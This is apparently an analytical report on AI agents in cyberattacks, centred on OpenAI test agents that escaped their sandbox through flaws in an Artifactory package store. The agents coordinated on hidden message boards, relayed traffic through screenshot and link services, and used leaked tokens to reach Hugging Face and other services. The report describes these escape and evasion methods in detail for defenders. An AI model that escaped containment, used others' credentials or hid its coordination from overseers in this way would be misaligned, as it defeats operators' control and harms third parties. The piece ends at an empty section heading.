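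Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The designers had meant a model to break into the outward-facing machines before it could reach protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let it skip that step by making its connections appear to come from inside the network. One Windows protection for credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion.

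Other simplifications may have made Zero Energy harder than a real company. It had no users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old systems that build up in most organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt there, yet some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on that model.

The router mistake matters less for a hosting platform than for an ordinary company. A platform that opens strangers' files already gives an attacker a chance to start from the inside, as the July agents did when they ran commands on a worker. (The comparison is loose, since Zero Energy is a Windows network with no cloud services.)

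The absence of defenders in AISI's tests is harder to discount. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. This is encouraging for platforms that watch their systems closely, and it means that AISI's perfect scores could fall by an unknown amount against a competent security team.

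Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI describes the network that GPT-6 Astra defeated as hardened. The two organisations probably define "hardened" differently. The definition matters because one way a model can earn OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's early tests of Astra could not rule out that it has this ability.

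The model is also only part of what an attacker needs. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Testing a bare model on a cyber range may therefore understate what the same model can do a few months later with better software. AISI says that better software, a bigger budget or human help could each have improved the results on Zero Energy.

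### What changes when attempts are cheap

A human intruder has limited time and must choose which weaknesses to pursue, while an agent's operator can pursue many at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts has a 97% chance of completing it at least once in another ten. Even at a 1% success rate, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and at $168 each they would cost about $50,000.

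Real attempts on one platform are not independent. If a path does not exist, all 300 attempts to use it fail. If it does exist, a defender who notices the tenth attempt can close it before the eleventh. The formula still shows why a low success rate is weak protection when nobody monitors the failures.

Attackers who use an agent also lose less time when a route fails. People get tired or move on to an easier target, but JADEPUFFER's agent tried another route. A defender who blocks one route may have only minutes before the agent tests the next, so closing routes one by one as alerts come in is likely to be too slow.

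The third change is the amount of evidence. Hugging Face's engineers recovered records of more than 17,000 actions from the July intrusion, most of them failures, and had to work out which ones mattered. Many failed attempts can hide the one that succeeded, but they also give defenders many more chances to notice that something is wrong than a patient human intruder making a few careful moves would.

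### Old techniques, new speed

Many security specialists think agents have changed little of substance. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos after the July intrusion, argued that the fundamentals of the past three decades "still decide the outcome". The GTG-1002 group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and JADEPUFFER used published flaws. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models from several companies reached real systems during tests over the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

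In late November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks by criminals, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency says that attackers now work faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost, so organisations that neglect basic security have less margin for error.

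A week later, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC sounded more alarmed in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told all organisations that the calculation of risk had changed. In November the agency was describing what attackers were already doing, and in December what the strongest models could do without safeguards. The models on Zero Energy did original research to get in, so the claim that agents only repeat known tricks no longer describes what they can do, though it may still fit most attacks.

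It is less certain how much the extra ability has increased the harm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws. This fits poorly with a marked rise since September. AI-assisted attacks may have partly replaced others, or incident reports may have taken weeks to reach the agency.

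For a platform, whether these attacks are novel matters less than which of its defences rely on an attacker's limited patience. Obscure addresses, tedious chains of small obstacles and patches scheduled for next month all rely on it, and agents that are cheap to run weaken all of them. Deleting an unneeded credential or removing a service from the internet works however many attempts follow. The fundamentals still decide the outcome, as McKerchar says, but a platform now has much less time to get them right. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

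Platforms also can't count on the model's developer to stop an attack. In both the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach, the attackers got Claude's help by falsely claiming to be testing security. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 from its sustained activity, banned its accounts and warned the affected organisations. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no developer is monitoring the requests, and the first sign of an attack may be in the target's own logs.

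## How test agents reached the internet and used other companies' services

Unlike an attacked platform, a company that tests agents can guard against attacks by limiting which networks the agents can reach. OpenAI had set such limits before July, but its agents got past them through a piece of supporting software, then used the services of several companies that had nothing to do with the test.

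### The boundary OpenAI relied on

Each agent worked in a container, an environment with its own files and programs that shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. OpenAI restricted network access from outside the container, so those controls would still apply to an agent that took over its container.

Two services brought in material from outside. Artifactory, the package store, downloaded packages from public registries, kept copies and passed them on. WebCache fetched internet content under central rules, and only some workloads could use it. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its network access was limited to installing packages.

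With this arrangement, the containers don't need to contact public registries, installation is more reliable, and the operator has only one place to watch. But it relies on the store fetching only packages. The store needs internet access to fetch them, so anyone who can choose what it fetches has internet access too.

### Making the store fetch other things

The main type of flaw here is server-side request forgery. A user gives a server an address, and the server, without checking it properly, sends a request somewhere the user could not reach directly. Network controls treat the request as normal traffic from a trusted machine.

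The agent with the blocked spreadsheet task tried this on Artifactory on 8 May and failed, but agents succeeded on 26 May. On 12 June, one used the same method to make Artifactory query an interface meant only for programs on its own machine. Two weeks later, agents found a different kind of flaw: Artifactory renewed access tokens without properly checking their signatures. This gave them administrator rights, which they used to install plugins and run commands on Artifactory itself.

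After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of requests that agents could send. The new installation went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the installation went online, an agent got past the repaired boundary and reached a public bug tracker.

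An episode on 9 July is the best evidence of which controls worked. An agent broke out of its container and gained root access on the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked the agent when it tried to connect directly to the internet from there. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to contact.

OpenAI's explanation of the escape has changed. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents had moved through its research network until they reached a machine with internet access. Its update a week later and its technical report both describe Artifactory as the way out. The two versions may refer to the same events, since Artifactory had to have internet access, but they suggest different remedies. Stronger barriers between internal machines could stop agents that have to move through several machines, but they do little against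 a store like Artifactory that relays requests for anyone allowed to use it.

### The flaws JFrog fixed

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, so it had to install updates itself. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced on 27 July that fixes were available to all customers and that JFrog had already protected those using its cloud version.

The flaws below match OpenAI's descriptions of what its agents exploited. OpenAI gives a CVE number (the public identifier of a software flaw) only for the one in the image cache, so the other matches are inferences from JFrog's advisories.

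| Class of flaw | CVE | JFrog's rating | Fixed in version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server-side request forgery | CVE-2026-65618 | Medium | 7.133.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | CVE-2026-65923, 65924 and 65925 | Medium | 7.161.15 |
| Faulty signature check when renewing a token | CVE-2026-65616 | High | 7.146.27 |
| Unsafe loading of packaged data (deserialisation) | CVE-2026-65617 | High | 7.161.15 |
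| Writing outside the proper path of the image cache | CVE-2026-66384 | Medium | 7.161.16 |

(JFrog also fixed several of these in older branches of the software.)

All four request-forgery flaws are rated medium severity. That may be fair for an ordinary company, where such a flaw might expose an internal page. At OpenAI, the store was one of very few ways out of the sandbox, and a flaw of this type opened the whole boundary. An operator who patches the most severe flaws first could easily leave this one until later.

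The anonymous access setting may also have mattered. According to ToolsLib (2026), it is off by default, and JFrog warns in its release notes that several of the flaws could combine into a critical attack if it is on. It is unclear whether OpenAI had turned it on. OpenAI reports that on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year, and that part of the cache was readable without a login. But JFrog later fixed a flaw that could issue an anonymous token even with the setting off.

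JFrog calls remediation speed the leading factor in security and says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The July events don't support this very well, because fast patching closes flaws that somebody has reported, and these agents were finding new ones. Whichever event JFrog is counting from, agents got out through a different flaw on 8 July and took administrator rights over the store again on 13 July.

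Many more flaws remained to be found in Artifactory. JFrog's advisories list 43 published between 27 July and 28 August, compared with one in the preceding two years or so. The last of the 43, which JFrog rates critical, could let someone with network access but no account become an administrator under default settings. JFrog estimates that the July chain of events took 3 million GPU hours of computing, which is more than most attackers can afford, but an attacker who starts from a published flaw doesn't have to repeat that search.

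### How the store became a message board

The agents created their first message board without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credential that OpenAI had given the workloads for installing packages also let them store files. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and to write their own.

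OpenAI removed the credential in its July rebuild, but agents were leaving messages again on 8 July. The messages were in the names of directories, and Wijk and colleagues understand that creating these directories required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI had restricted agents' use of the store, but an agent that could install packages could still write to it.

Agents could also notice one another without exchanging messages. Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see which packages others were fetching. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase one agent as reasoning that the paths other users had fetched were in the cache and that this was important.

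OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues found that the main board opened that evening, about five hours after a smaller one, so OpenAI's time probably refers to the smaller board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages on the main board. They put the sender and recipient in the directory names, and adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting each other's work. The main board held more than 70,000 messages and files, but agents also used many other channels. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

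A run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget, and what the agent learned is normally lost. The board preserved this information, so agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July could start from earlier agents' discoveries, including working routes to the internet, and one successful escape could help hundreds of agents.

On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the cache. They used these to regain administrator rights over Artifactory without having to find a new way in.

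OpenAI had separated the containers but let them all write to the same store. An operator can avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the store, or by filling the store in advance and making it read-only for agents. Erasing the store's contents between runs also helps, though agents running at the same time could still communicate. A shared credential makes the problem worse because the operator can't tell which agent wrote what.

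### Read requests that write

Early in the July escape, the agents could make only GET requests. Operators often treat this kind of access as safe because, under web standards, GET requests should only read data, but individual websites don't have to follow that rule.

Another group of OpenAI agents had exposed the problem weeks earlier. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages the agents posted on a German wiki over six weeks under 3,700 self-chosen names. The agents' sandbox blocked them from writing to the internet, but the wiki accepted edits through GET requests. Willison called the assumption behind such a sandbox "quite naïve".

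According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the "wiki incident" as a case of misalignment and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

The agents also found services that would send a blocked request for them. Microlink, a company that runs web browsers on demand, found its name in the recovered wiki posts. Microlink (2026) explains that an agent sent it a permitted GET request containing a short program. Microlink's browser ran the program, which sent a different kind of request to a US government spending database, and the agent received the answer even though only the GET request had passed through the sandbox. Microlink appears in 11 of about 14,600 recovered edits, and nine of those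 11 contain such a request.

Another method described in the wiki posts exploited the sandbox's list of trusted names. Traffic to any address with a particular cloud-storage ending bypassed the security proxy, so the agents made up a name with that ending and pointed it to a different server. A sandbox that allows destinations by name therefore also has to check where the traffic goes.

In July, agents built a similar relay from free services. They stored a script in a chain of shortened links, or packed it into a web address that a testing site would turn into a page. A screenshot service then opened the page in its own browser, which ran the script. The script wrote its results onto the page, and the agent read them from the screenshot. Swarm traces reports hundreds of ways of encoding the scripts. Agents encrypted some scripts and stored the key in a different chain of links, so a filter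 that searched web addresses for suspicious text would have found little to recognise.

### An open application on Modal

On 9 July, the agents took over the Modal customer's application, a CyberGym tool that compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet. Instructions for exploiting it appeared on the message board at 03:32 UTC, and an agent first ran code on the application at 08:30. By 20:16, two agents had an interactive root shell, so they no longer had to submit commands one at a time.

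The agents used the machine to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, to forward requests, and to publish results where other agents could collect them. According to the engineers' account, which Schneier quotes, the machine had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents later used stolen credentials to connect it to Hugging Face's private network.

News of the base raised the question of whether Modal had been hacked too. A cloud platform is compromised if an intruder crosses the barriers between customers or reaches the provider's own systems. Every customer then has reason to replace its credentials and check its data. If the intruder stays inside one customer's container, the damage is limited to that customer and anything its credentials give access to.

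Modal maintains that the agents only ran code inside the customer's own container and that no other customer's workloads were affected. OpenAI, which has the agents' records, agrees, though it also cites Modal's assurance. Hugging Face was at first unclear on this point, then revised its post to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way", as Fortune noted.

It is less clear whether the customer's application had a flaw or was simply open to anyone. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that anyone could use it to run code, but also that it "had a vulnerability that was exploited". In a later note, Modal described the application as designed to run strangers' code. If that is right, the agents needed no flaw to get started, and the customer's mistake was to put the application online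 without limiting who could use it or what it could contact.

Modal says it never exposes a sandbox without authentication by default. It advises customers to require a login, restrict which addresses can connect, limit outbound traffic and treat users' code as untrusted. For this application, limiting outbound traffic may have been the most important measure. A service that runs strangers' code will sometimes run hostile code even if it requires a login, but without open internet access the agents could not have used this one to attack anyone else. A provider could apply that limit by default to any application that accepts anonymous code, rather than only advise it.

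### Storage and relays

The Modal application was one of several outside resources that the agents used. OpenAI says its models used exposed credentials to access four accounts, each on a different service, during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other evaluations. The agents used one of the four accounts as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. They also used many public services without breaking into them.

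| Resource | What agents used it for | What they compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym application on Modal | Running commands and forwarding traffic | One customer's container |
| Account at "Organization 1" | Storing files, credentials and attack material | One user's account |
| Hugging Face Spaces (in May) | Relaying web requests | User accounts, through exposed tokens |
| Link shorteners | Storing scripts in pieces | Nothing |
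| Screenshot service | Running scripts and returning results | Nothing |
| Paste and request-capture sites | Passing data along | Nothing |

The storage account belonged to a user of Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a service that stores packages and container images. Agents found the account's credentials in a public archive at 18:14 UTC on 9 July and uploaded their first image 45 minutes later. They kept using the account until 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond that account. *Swarm traces* reports that agents uploaded vulnerable images to Docker Hub, a public registry for container images, but OpenAI hasn't said whether Docker Hub is Organization 1.

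The storage account also gave the agents a way to attack Artifactory from outside. On 13 July, they placed a specially built package in the account and had Artifactory fetch it. Processing the package triggered the deserialisation flaw and let the agents run code on Artifactory. In another attack, an agent got Artifactory to save an agent-made container image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image, so that its assigned target would load it and become easy to break into. OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran the image.

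Agents had used Hugging Face as a relay weeks before the July intrusion there. On 26 May, agents that could reach the web through WebCache used exposed tokens to publish a small forwarding program as a Space. The program responded four minutes after they deployed it and relayed a Google search a minute later. The agents then used it to set up a second relay under another account. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. The episode does show that WebCache's central rules allowed requests that created new content on other people's sites.

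### What these services could do

Requiring a login by default would have kept the agents out of the Modal customer's application, at least until they found a valid credential, but it would not have helped at Organization 1, where they already had one. New accounts seem to have been harder to get. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to build programs to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen no agent create an account.

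Services that run a browser for others can also limit relaying. A screenshot service rarely needs to let a page collect data from unrelated sites, and it could refuse to open pages from known relays. The same restriction would remove much of what customers pay for in a programmable browser service. Microlink noticed about 200,000 unusual requests in June and let them run because they were a tiny fraction of its traffic. It still considers them a valid use.

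Microlink has a point, because a researcher collecting public spending figures might send exactly the same request, and the company had no way of knowing that a sandbox was supposed to block it. But it could reserve its riskier functions for customers it can identify, and ask a customer about any sudden rise in traffic. An operator whose agents have escaped might then learn about it from Microlink.

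Link shorteners had clearer signs of abuse. If the agents created their nearly one million links over the five or six days of the attack, they averaged about two per second, mostly through one shortener. The links also led to fragments of code, whereas a normal short link leads to an article or a shop. A limit on new links per user would have slowed the agents, though less if they spread their requests across several relays.

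Each of these services handled only one step. The shortener stored encoded text, and the screenshot service opened a web page. Even with good abuse detection, any one of them might have noticed only a customer behaving oddly, so most of the responsibility for containing the agents stays with their operator.

### OpenAI's redesigned boundary

After discovering its role in the intrusion, OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from the agents' research environment and later removed Artifactory from the environment. Its August report describes a longer-term design, parts of which were still in progress then.

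High-risk or untrusted code now has to run in a virtual machine, which has its own operating-system kernel, so an agent that compromises that kernel does not automatically control the physical machine. The supporting services need similar protection. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container to the machine that ran it, then moved through OpenAI's connected systems. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing services that the sandboxes can still reach.

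Two separate layers limit network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If the layers are independent, an agent has to defeat both. But a second layer of the same kind would not have stopped the July escape, because both layers would have allowed traffic to the package store. The more relevant change is a ban on transitive internet access for high-risk workloads, which may not connect to the internet directly or through an intermediary.

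OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Network rules offer little protection if an agent can gain the access needed to change them. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic to internal machines, potentially exposing part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet.

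The design makes one exception for high-risk workloads, which may still use a cached internet service when a specific workflow needs it. Other research can get live fetching case by case. Agents cannot use the cache to reach the internet or leave messages if it holds only pages that staff have stored in advance and agents cannot add to it. But if an agent's request can make the cache fetch a new page, it could fail in the same way as Artifactory. OpenAI's wording suggests that the cache for high-risk work holds only pages stored in advance, but doesn't confirm this.

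OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the new boundary regularly. Those tests need to cover every service a sandbox can reach, and check whether an agent can make the service fetch from an address the agent chooses or store data for another agent to find. Hosting platforms can run the same tests on the workers that open their users' files.

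## Exposed credentials

Besides internet access, OpenAI's agents needed an account token to upload a dataset to Hugging Face. They used tokens that other people had left in public, and OpenAI saw no agent create an account.

### How secrets become public

Many leaks start when a programmer writes a token directly into a script to get it working, which is called hard-coding, and later publishes the script. A notebook, which stores code together with its results, can also save a token that the code printed. Deleting the token afterwards often doesn't help, because the repository's history keeps the older version. Tokens also leak through configuration files and error messages posted on paste sites, where people share snippets of text, and other sites archive these posts.

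Datasets collect secrets that people have already exposed elsewhere. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a case in which someone pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's cloud key into a chatbot. The key ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies spread from there. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined published conversations about programming and confirmed that 111 of the 209 conversations flagged by its filters contained real secrets. Some of the keys were still in use.

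Storing secrets separately from the code, as official advice recommends, doesn't always prevent a leak. Hugging Face lets the developer of a Space do this, but the program may then print the secrets in its log. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied 972,546 hosted AI applications and found that any Hugging Face user could obtain the logs of public Spaces, although the website hid them. Their software flagged 936 applications that might be logging secrets. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed that 94 were.

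Developers also copy leaked credentials from one another's applications. The container image of an official application on Replicate, another hosting platform, contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account. Gu and colleagues found the same token in the images of 76 other applications.

AI agents also leak credentials. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but it only matched patterns and did not test the keys. In November 2026, an agent building malware on Hugging Face ran the malware on its own machine and published its own API key and database password, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

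An agent that searches widely will come across some of these secrets even if it is looking for something else. Many services begin all their tokens with a fixed prefix, so a text search can find them, though many of the matches are false. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark in which 761 search patterns produced 97,479 candidates, of which only 15,084 were real. A security team has to spend time on each false alarm, but an agent can discard a dead token after one failed request.

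### The credentials OpenAI's agents used

The agents obtained all of the following credentials without breaching a platform.

| Date (2026) | Credential | Where it was | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 May | One Hugging Face user token | Public, location not given | Looking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Six Hugging Face user tokens | Public, location not given | Writing files and setting up relays |
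| 9 July | Login for an account at Organization 1 | Archive of a paste site | Storing files and attack material |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face tokens with write access | Public dataset on Hugging Face | Shared with other agents before the break-in |

In the first case, an agent in training needed the protein database file that another agent had asked for in Artifactory the day before. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and used somebody's exposed token to look for it there.

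At 20:04 UTC on 26 May, one of the agents saved a file in a repository linked to a real user's account. OpenAI identifies this as the earliest confirmed file its agents wrote to an outside platform. About an hour later, agents requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets. A dataset owner who approves such a request trusts that the account belongs to the person it names. OpenAI does not say whether either owner approved.

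On 10 July, an agent confirmed that the 14 accounts it had found had write access to Hugging Face, and posted their tokens on the message board at 09:41 UTC. The first upload to extract production credentials came about 19 hours later. OpenAI says agents used exposed user tokens and flaws in the platform, but it does not say which token was used for that upload.

These tokens gave access to their owners' repositories, not to Hugging Face's servers. They were useful to the agents mainly because they allowed an upload, which the agents used to break in through a flaw in the worker. A new free account would also have allowed the upload. Revoking all 14 tokens on 9 July would have protected their owners and delayed the agents, but the worker would still have been vulnerable, and the agents might have found other tokens or eventually got past the sign-up checks.

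### How many tokens an agent needs

The formula for repeated attack attempts also applies to exposed tokens. If an agent collects 100 of them, each with an independent 5% chance of still working, the chance of at least one live token is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Expiry reduces the 5% chance that a token is live. If the owners created the tokens at a steady rate over the past three years and tokens now expire after 90 days, only about 8% are new enough to work, and the chance falls to roughly 0.4%. This assumes that old and new tokens were equally likely to be live before expiry was introduced. New ones are usually more likely to be live, so expiry would help somewhat less. Automatically revoking nine in ten live tokens would cut the 5% to 0.5%.

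| Control | Chance that one token works | At least one live among 100 | At least one live among 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| Revocation of nine in ten | 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Expiry after 90 days | 0.41% | 34% | 98% |
| Both | 0.041% | 4% | 34% |

Either control appears effective against an agent with 100 tokens but nearly useless against one with 1,000. An agent can cancel out a tenfold improvement in a control by searching ten times as widely, which takes little effort. Controls on leaked tokens therefore have to remove almost all the live ones or work in combination.

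Real tokens are not independent. The Replicate team's token appeared in 77 container images, but it gave an attacker only one chance because it was the same token in each. Live tokens can also turn up in batches, as the 14 in July did.

### What researchers have counted

People have found exposed Hugging Face tokens in large numbers since at least 2023. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reports that in December of that year, researchers at the startup Lasso Security found 1,681 tokens in code repositories, and that these gave access to the repositories of 723 organisations. Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023) adds that 655 users' tokens had write permission.

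In May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the system that stored secrets for Spaces. According to its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), the company suspected that somebody had read some of the secrets, and it revoked a number of tokens. It also said it had improved its ability to find and invalidate leaked tokens.

Two years later, in 2026, Truffle Security, Ayrey's company, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. They included 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access and 318 Docker Hub tokens that could publish container images. The scan began before the July intrusion became public, so the 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found were probably a small part of what was available.

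Most of the databases that these credentials opened were small, and many had names suggesting tutorials or side projects. Truffle sells secret scanning, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. But it tested whether the credentials worked, which makes its count more reliable than one based only on pattern matching. Gu and colleagues report 3,418 different hard-coded tokens in 4,846 applications, but don't say how many worked.

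The security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*. That is about a fifth more than GitGuardian's count of 23.77 million for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the 2024 figure is a vendor's measurement and depends on what the vendor's detectors cover and how it removes duplicates.

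Many exposed secrets also stay valid for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% a year later. For credentials first detected in 2025, it puts the share at 77%.

These rates make the 5% in the example look low. At 64%, an attacker with five independent tokens would have the same 99.4% chance of holding at least one that works as an attacker with 100 tokens at 5%. But GitGuardian started with secrets that worked when it found them, so the rate would be lower for secrets an agent happens to find.

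Truffle's scan checked specifically for tokens to PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm, and found none that worked. Ayrey doesn't explain why, but both stores let projects publish without a stored token, which may have reduced the number in circulation.

### Scanning uploads

Hugging Face runs TruffleHog, Truffle's open-source scanner, whenever a user pushes files to a repository. The scanner looks for strings that look like secrets and tests each one with the service that would have issued it. Hugging Face emails the user only about secrets that work, and users can turn these emails off.

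Verification removes most false alarms but misses some real secrets. A network error can make a working token look invalid. According to GitGuardian, about 46% of critical secrets come from services that offer no way to check them. A scanner that reads only pushed files will also miss secrets in a program's logs or its base container image.

Gu and colleagues found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of 3,209 Hugging Face applications and concluded that the platform's detection has significant gaps. Their figures don't quite establish this, because some tokens may no longer have worked and some developers may have ignored an email warning. If so, a better detector would change little, and the platform would achieve much more by blocking uploads that contain live secrets.

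An email to the uploader may also reach the wrong person, because someone who uploads a dataset of collected code or conversations usually doesn't own the secrets in it and can't revoke them. Hugging Face can look up the owner of its own tokens, but it would need to report an exposed cloud key to the cloud provider.

### Revoking what people find

Revocation makes every copy of a token useless at once, including copies that nobody has found. GitHub automatically revokes its own personal tokens when somebody pushes them to a public repository, and it revokes classic ones after a year without use. It also reports exposed tokens from other companies to the companies that issued them. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* says the company automatically revokes its own tokens when it learns that they have leaked in a public GitHub repository.

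Since April 2025, GitHub has also let anyone who finds an exposed personal token have it revoked, wherever it leaked (GitHub, 2025). It has since extended this to the tokens that applications use (GitHub, 2026). Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a similar service. The finder needs no rights over the account, can submit several tokens in one request, and gets the same reply whether or not the tokens exist, so an attacker can't use the service to test them. The owner receives an email. One such request would disable all 14 tokens the agents found.

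Reporting exposed credentials prevents misuse only if a well-meaning finder arrives first and the report gets through. In September 2025, attackers were stealing PyPI tokens through malicious build scripts on GitHub. According to PyPI (2025), a GitGuardian researcher emailed PyPI about it on 5 September, but the message went to spam and PyPI did not see it until the 10th. By contrast, OpenAI's agents began using the Organization 1 account 45 minutes after finding its login.

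Revoking a leaked token also breaks any production service that relies on it, and GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked secrets active for fear of outages. Automatic revocation disables the token without waiting for the owner to decide. That seems right for a public token with write access, since the owner can recover from an outage by issuing a new token, whereas an intruder's changes may go unnoticed.

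### Limiting what a token can do

Hugging Face's read and write tokens cover every repository their owner can access, including those of the owner's organisation, while fine-grained tokens cover only selected repositories. In its 2024 disclosure, Hugging Face announced that fine-grained tokens were now the default and that it planned to drop read and write tokens "in the near future", but its documentation still listed them in August 2026.

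According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, an organisation's administrators can require fine-grained tokens and approve each one, but this is a paid feature and is off by default. On the most expensive plans, they can also revoke a member's token for their own organisation, but the token keeps working everywhere else.

Fine-grained tokens would probably not have prevented the first break-in, because a token that can write to a single dataset repository can still upload a malicious file there. Limiting a token to one repository mainly protects the owner's other repositories. A read-only token could not have been used to upload the file, so developers who only download models are safer with read-only tokens.

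A platform can also accept a token only from approved network addresses. This would stop most strangers who find a token in a dataset. *Hugging Face Access Token*, a guide from the identity software company SailPoint, says that Hugging Face's tokens have no such option. The restriction is awkward for people who work from laptops, and many customers of a cloud provider may share the same addresses. It also fails when the intruder controls an approved machine, as OpenAI's agents did once they were running commands on Hugging Face's workers.

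### Replacing stored tokens

On 8 June 2026, a month before the intrusion, Hugging Face introduced a way for automated build systems to publish without a stored token. These systems test and release software whenever a developer changes the code. The build system issues a signed statement identifying the repository a job belongs to. Hugging Face checks the signature, confirms that the owner has approved that repository, and returns a temporary token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, this token lasts one hour and works for only one repository, whereas a personal token lasts until somebody revokes it. On 31 July, Docker began accepting short-lived tokens from GitHub's build system for paying organisations and some open-source projects (Docker, 2026).

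Tokens that agents find in datasets and archives have usually been there for a while, so nearly all of them would be useless if tokens expired after an hour. A one-hour lifetime gives less protection against an attacker who steals a token while a job is running. PyPI, which uses the same method, warns that an attacker can exchange a stolen identity statement for new tokens until the statement expires, and that a weak build script can be as bad as a leaked credential.

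The method also doesn't cover people working on laptops and in notebooks, for whom Hugging Face still recommends stored tokens, with a separate token for each use. For AI agents, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* proposes keeping keys out of the text that the model reads. A separate program holds the key and adds it to outgoing requests. The model then can't post the key on a forum, but it can still misuse the access the program gives it.

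### Who can act

A token's owner can limit its permissions when creating it and can replace it later, but often doesn't know that it has leaked. A site that hosts a leaked copy can delete that copy and warn people, but the token keeps working and other copies remain. Only the owner and the platform that issued the token can disable it, and the platform can disable thousands of users' tokens at once.

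At Organization 1, these were three separate parties, and the service could only have learned of the leak by searching public archives or receiving a report.

The 14 tokens were a simpler case, because Hugging Face had issued them and hosted the dataset that exposed them. Neither company has explained why the tokens still worked. Hugging Face may have missed them, or found them and only sent emails. A platform can check its own tokens against its records without contacting another company, so it could regularly search all its public files, including old uploads, for its tokens and revoke every match.

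## Uploaded datasets and models that run code on the host

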